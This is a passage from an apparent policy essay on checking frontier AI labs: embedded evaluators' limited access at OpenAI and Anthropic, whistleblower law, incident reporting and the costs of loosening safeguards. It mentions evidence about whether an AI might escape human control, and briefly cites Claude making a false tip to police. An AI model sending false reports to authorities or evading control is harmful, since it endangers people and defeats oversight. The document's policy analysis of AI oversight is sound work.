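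OpenAI has been more restrictive. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's and that the pilot lasts six weeks. OpenAI approves which staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. However, Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the safety committee that can halt a release.

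Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. It may make models safer, but it isn't much of a check on OpenAI.

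NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further limits. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. She said employees often show evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

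Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that even Anthropic's version is inadequate. METR has too few people, some of them have close social ties to lab employees (as METR itself discloses), and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. A law could solve the last problem by guaranteeing access and letting a regulator choose the evaluators. But it wouldn't create more qualified people, and in a small field most of them will have friends at the labs.

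Auditors check a company against standards, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that the evidence itself should be public so that people can work out what the standards should be. If she is right, Anthropic's redactions do more harm than they seem to, because they also keep other researchers from learning how to judge such evidence. However, some of the evidence could help thieves or reckless developers, and publishing it wouldn't make a lab act on what it learned. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on a lab's decisions.

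### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Whistleblower protection makes it harder for leaders to treat internal critics as threats. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees for reporting a serious danger. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The European Union's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

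California's protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department may have to rely on older, more general laws. The list of people they can report to under this protection doesn't include outside evaluators. If OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers over what they told METR, as Korbak's account suggests, this part of the law might not help them. Labs now invite evaluators to find problems, so legislators could reasonably add them to the list, while still letting a lab punish someone who unnecessarily discloses dangerous technical details.

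SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law's definition of these incidents mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably not qualify. The state will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027, so for now the public depends on journalists and on what labs choose to disclose.

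Incident reports show whether controls work, as long as people use the reports to fix problems. If newspapers rank labs by their number of incidents, labs will look for them less carefully. If a regulator sets a target for the number of reports, it will get trivial ones. It would be better to publish what went wrong, how the lab found out, and what it changed.

### What loosening can cost

Reducing a safety organization's control may also remove protection that people need. Suppose a safeguard prevents a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million people, but causes 500 deaths a year by delaying medical research. Keeping it for six months after the danger had passed would cause 250 deaths. If a deadlocked legislature let it lapse for six months while the danger remained, the lapse would save 250 lives but cause 5,000 expected deaths. Automatic expiry is fine for rules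 with lower stakes, such as those for guard dog trainers. For a safeguard like this one, legislators should have to hold a review and a public vote by a fixed date, but the safeguard should stay in force if they fail to agree.

The people who check an organization can also come to pursue a means for its own sake. An evaluator needs access to the lab and may start softening its reports to keep it. Trustees who choose their own successors may come to care mostly about the trust's reputation. Adding another body to watch them only moves the problem to that body. It helps to use several evaluators and to require each to publish what it asked for and what the lab refused, because others can then notice if one stops asking difficult questions.

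Whistleblower protection, useful incident reports, secure access for evaluators and an independent chair can all reduce self-serving control without removing any safeguards. So can a mandatory review that keeps the rule in place until somebody decides. These measures take staff time and risk leaking secrets, but a lab can limit the leaks without choosing who evaluates it. Automatic expiry, short terms for experts, mandates that name benefits, and conditions for loosening controls all carry more risk. They can end controls that have outlived their purpose, but also ones that people still need if officials misjudge the danger. Directors with the power to dismiss leaders can remove a reckless chief executive, but also a careful one who has just delayed a profitable model.
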